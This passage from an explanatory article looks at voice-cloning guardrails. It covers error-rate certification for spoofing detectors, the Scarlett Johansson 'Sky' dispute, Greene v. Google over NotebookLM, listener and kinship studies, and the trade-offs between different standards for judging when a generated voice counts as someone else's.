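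The limits may be far above the true error rates. Suppose a detector gives 95% of synthetic clips a 10% probability of being human and the other 5% a 90% probability. Its true error rate is 5%, but the lowest limit the inequality allows is about 44%, even before the safety margin. Kushnir and colleagues acknowledge that an overcautious limit can be hard to distinguish from a weak detector. They used 200,000 clips for one generator. If those clips were independent, counting the mistakes would have estimated the error rate to within about 0.2 percentage points, with 95% confidence.

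For some ordinary changes to a recording, such as a moderate volume adjustment, the method could certify that the detector's decision would almost never change for about 99% of clips. For other changes, it could certify this for fewer than 10% of clips.

PV-VASM covers spoofing detectors but not yet spoofing-aware verification, which the team leaves for future work. A developer can already apply the simpler counting method to a voice guardrail by generating many clones of consenting people and counting how many the verifier misses. Either method gives an error rate for clips drawn at random from a known generator. An attacker may succeed more often than that rate by making many clips, choosing the most promising ones or using a generator the developer never tested.

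## When does a generated voice count as someone else's?

A blocked-voice rule is meant to stop listeners from mistaking a generated voice for a particular person's, but a verifier only compares speakers. A soundalike resembles someone's voice without being copied from it. A perfect verifier would classify it as a different speaker, so the guardrail would let it through even if every listener thought they were hearing the person whose voice is blocked.

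### The "Sky" dispute

In May 2024, the actress Scarlett Johansson accused OpenAI of copying her voice for Sky, one of five voices then in ChatGPT. She had voiced an AI companion in the 2013 film *Her*, and she said that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had twice tried to license her voice. OpenAI withdrew Sky but said that it had never meant the voice to imitate Johansson's, and that it had hired a different actress months before Altman approached her.

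The broadcaster NPR asked a speech laboratory at Arizona State University to compare the voices. According to Connecticut Public's *Voice analysis shows striking similarity between Scarlett Johansson and ChatGPT* (2024), the researchers used several AI models to compare Sky with about 600 professional actresses. Johansson's voice was closer to Sky than 98% of the others, but the models often rated Anne Hathaway and Keri Russell as closer still. Sky and Johansson had the same estimated vocal tract length, but Sky was slightly higher pitched and more expressive, and Johansson sounded a little breathier. Visar Berisha, who led the analysis, concluded that the voices were "similar but likely not identical".

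Johansson's voice was closer to Sky's than 98% of the 600 actresses' voices were, but about a dozen actresses were at least as close. If all 600 had been on a protected list, a threshold low enough to flag Sky as Johansson would also have flagged it as those other actresses. Nor can the ranking show whether OpenAI imitated Johansson on purpose. Listeners had singled her out before anyone measured the voices, so she would probably have ranked high even if the resemblance was a coincidence.

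IT Brew's *Synthetic media expert finds no voice match between Scarlett Johansson's real voice* (2024) reports that another expert found no match between Johansson and Sky. But CASMI's *OpenAI's Misstep with Scarlett Johansson's Voice*, a commentary from a research centre at Northwestern University, reports that Sky fooled Johansson's friends. Both could be true, since a different woman's voice can still fool people who know Johansson.

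### David Greene and the NotebookLM voice

David Greene, a former host of NPR's *Morning Edition*, sued Google in January 2026 over NotebookLM, a tool that turns documents into podcast-style conversations. In his complaint, *Greene v. Google* (2026), he alleges that the default male host has his sound, tone, cadence and mannerisms. Google called the allegations "baseless" and said it had used a paid professional actor, according to Neowin's *NPR host David Greene sues Google over NotebookLM voice*.

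The complaint cites a forensic company that compared the two voices. The company reported a "confidence rating" of 53–60%, on a scale from −100% to 100%, that Google had trained the software on Greene's voice. It treats anything above 50% as "relatively high" evidence that two samples come from the same speaker.

The scale for these figures has the same range as a cosine score multiplied by 100, although the company's method is proprietary. The figures aren't probabilities, because the scale includes negative values. Comparing two voices measures how alike they sound and can't establish which recordings Google used. An actor who happened to sound like Greene could produce the same result. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that the lawsuit offers no proof for its allegation that Google trained on Greene's voice.

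The company also compared the NotebookLM voice with other NPR hosts and found little or no similarity. This makes it less likely that the score merely reflects a public-radio style of speaking. But it doesn't show how many other American men would score above 50%. Finding that out would take a large comparison group like the 600 actresses.

Such scores may be common. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) matched each of 220 American speakers with the other speaker whose TitaNet embedding was closest. These pairs had an average cosine similarity of 0.6, so even in a fairly small pool, the closest matches between strangers scored, on average, as high as the top of Greene's range. The comparison is rough because the forensic company may have used a different verifier, and because Barrington and colleagues compared recordings of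 the same scripted text, which probably raised the scores.

Google moved the case to federal court, arguing that Greene's complaint was about copied recordings and that federal copyright law therefore displaced his state-law claims. In July 2026 a judge sent the case back to the California court. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Remand* (2026) holds that Greene's claims concern the voice NotebookLM produces, not the recordings that went into it, and that nobody can copyright a voice. It relies on *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988), in which the defendant had licensed a song and hired a singer to imitate the original artist. Google objected that a human had done the imitating in *Midler*, but the judge found that the reasoning covers voice imitation in general.

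The law firm Loeb & Loeb's *Greene v. Google LLC* (2026) explains that the federal judge did not decide whether Greene had a valid claim. In October, Coats's *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court* (2026) reported that a California judge had overruled Google's demurrer, an argument that a claim fails even if its factual allegations are true. Greene can therefore pursue the case, but the ruling doesn't establish that Google imitated him.

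### How well do people match voices?

Barrington and colleagues also tested whether people confuse voices that a verifier scores as similar. They played pairs of clips to 304 listeners and asked whether both came from the same person. The table shows how often the median listener answered "same person".

| Pair of clips | "Same person" answers |
|---|---|
| Two real clips of one person | 100% |
| A real clip and a clone of that person | 83.3% |
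| Real clips of two people with close embeddings | 11.1% |

The last row shows that people can usually tell apart voices that score 0.6 on average, so a guardrail that blocked every voice scoring above 0.5 would have blocked many that hardly anyone would confuse. The second row shows the opposite mismatch, in which listeners sometimes heard a copied voice as a different person's.

These listeners heard both clips one after the other, but someone who hears a voice in an advertisement has to compare it with a memory, so familiarity matters. Lavan, Kreitewolf and colleagues (*Familiarity and task context shape the use of acoustic information in voice identity perception*, 2021) cite earlier experiments in which changes of speaking style or language made voices harder to match, and people who knew the voices coped better than people who did not. In their own experiment, they played pairs of short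 clips of two characters from the television series *Breaking Bad* to people who had and had not watched the series.

Both groups were more likely to answer "same person" when the two recordings were acoustically similar, so listeners and verifiers seem to use some of the same information. Familiarity also helped when people sorted many clips by speaker in *Sorting through the impact of familiarity when processing vocal identity*. Listeners who knew the voices were better both at grouping clips of one speaker and at separating clips of different speakers.

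Recognising a voice without a second clip to compare it with is harder. *The Temporal Lobes Differentiate between the Voices of Famous and Unknown People* (2012) describes an experiment with 80 voices, 70 of them famous. On average, listeners classified more than 40 of the 80 as unfamiliar, and since only ten were unknown, they failed to recognise more than 30 famous voices.

The measured resemblance between a generated voice and a real one depends on what listeners are asked. Few people may name Scarlett Johansson if a developer plays a voice and asks whose it is, but asking whether it sounds like her is a leading question.

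### Relatives

Family members tend to sound alike. Mishra and Kinnunen (2026), in *Kinship Verification Using Voice*, tested verifiers on celebrities and their relatives. ReDimNet's equal error rate rose from 5.3% when the different-speaker pairs were unrelated to 9.8% when they were relatives, and ECAPA-TDNN's rose from 7.4% to 13.0%. Same-sex siblings were harder to tell apart than a brother and a sister.

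This weakness is hard to see in overall averages. Only 3.4% of the different-speaker pairs were relatives, so ReDimNet's overall rate was 5.4%, barely above the rate for unrelated people. Most benchmarks don't report results for relatives separately.

Identical twins are the extreme case of people who sound alike. *Audio-Visual Kinship Verification* (2019) reviews studies in which twins' voices confused both listeners and automatic systems, though the datasets were small. If a system blocks any generated voice that matches a celebrity's, it could stop the celebrity's twin from using a synthetic version of their own voice. If it instead requires a match to the voice of someone who has consented, one twin might be able to authorise a clone of the other.

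### The missing label

To calculate a miss rate, a developer needs a set of outputs that the guardrail should have blocked. Clones are easy to label because the developer knows whose recording was used to make each one. Soundalikes come with no such label, and OpenAI's proposal for a "no-go voice list" did not provide one.

Suppose a guardrail checks 1,000 generated voices against one celebrity's voice and blocks 20. In the invented results below, its apparent performance depends on what counts as the celebrity's voice.

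| A voice is too similar if | Voices that qualify | Blocked | Miss rate | Mistaken blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the model copied it from her recordings | 10 | 9 | 10% | 11 of 20 |
| at least half of listeners take it for hers | 25 | 15 | 40% | 5 of 20 |
| at least a quarter of listeners take it for hers | 40 | 18 | 55% | 2 of 20 |
| its score is above the threshold | 20 | 20 | 0% | 0 of 20 |

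The guardrail makes the same decisions in every row. It is perfect in the last row only because that row defines a violation as whatever the guardrail flags. The choice of threshold also depends on how a violation is defined, because the definition affects both the miss rate and the false alarm rate in the weighted cost.

A listening test can supply labels if the developer first decides who listens, what they hear and what question they answer. With 100 independent listeners, a result of 50% is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way. Recruiting more people would make the percentage more precise, but the developer would still have to decide whether the limit should be half or a quarter of listeners.

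### Who gains and who loses under each standard

A standard based on copying protects anyone, famous or not, whose recordings a company used without permission. It can also protect people whose voices never appear in the output. Book narrators and others have sued over the alleged use of their voices to develop AI, and Google and Meta have asked judges to dismiss such suits, according to MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026). Voice actors who naturally sound like a celebrity do not violate this standard, because nobody copied the celebrity's recordings.

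A standard based on where a voice came from gives a celebrity no protection if a company hires an imitator or a user creates a similar voice from a written description. It also can't be enforced from the audio alone, because showing where a voice came from takes training records, contracts and casting documents. The account IT Brew quotes of how OpenAI cast Sky relied on such documents, along with recordings, casting directors and the actress's agent.

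A standard based on listeners' mistakes protects the audience as well as the imitated person. A false endorsement from a soundalike misleads people as much as one from a clone. Greene relies partly on this standard in his complaint, arguing that "regardless of the precise technical means used", ordinary listeners reasonably believed the voice was his.

This standard protects famous people more, because strangers can't mistake a voice for one they have never heard. For a private person, the relevant listeners are family and friends, whom a scammer might call but a developer can hardly recruit for a test. The standard also puts voice actors at a disadvantage if they naturally sound like someone else. An actress speaking in her everyday voice could fail the listening test without imitating anyone, unlike the singer in *Midler*, who was told to sound as much like the record as possible. A rule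 limited to deliberate imitation would protect the actress, but a verifier can't detect intent.

A fixed score is the easiest standard to apply, because a developer can check a voice before releasing it and an outsider with the same verifier can repeat the check. But the result depends on the verifier. In the Sky analysis, Johansson was not always the closest match. The score also leaves out some of what listeners notice. Greene complains about cadence and mannerisms as well as tone, and speaker embeddings contain little information about rhythm, so a good impressionist might score low and still fool people.

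Under a fixed score, false matches harm voice actors. Even at the strict false accept rate of 0.01% that Hong and colleagues chose for their clone tests, a celebrity's voice would match about 10,000 of every 100 million unrelated people. The celebrity's relatives would match more often, as would speakers in groups with high similarity scores. Any of these people who worked as a voice actor could lose the right to license their own voice to a service that used the list.

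A service could exempt actors who document that a voice is their own with a consent recording and proof of identity. This would protect their work and be consistent with a standard based on copying. But the exempted voice would still mislead the same listeners, so a celebrity in Johansson's position would have the same complaint.
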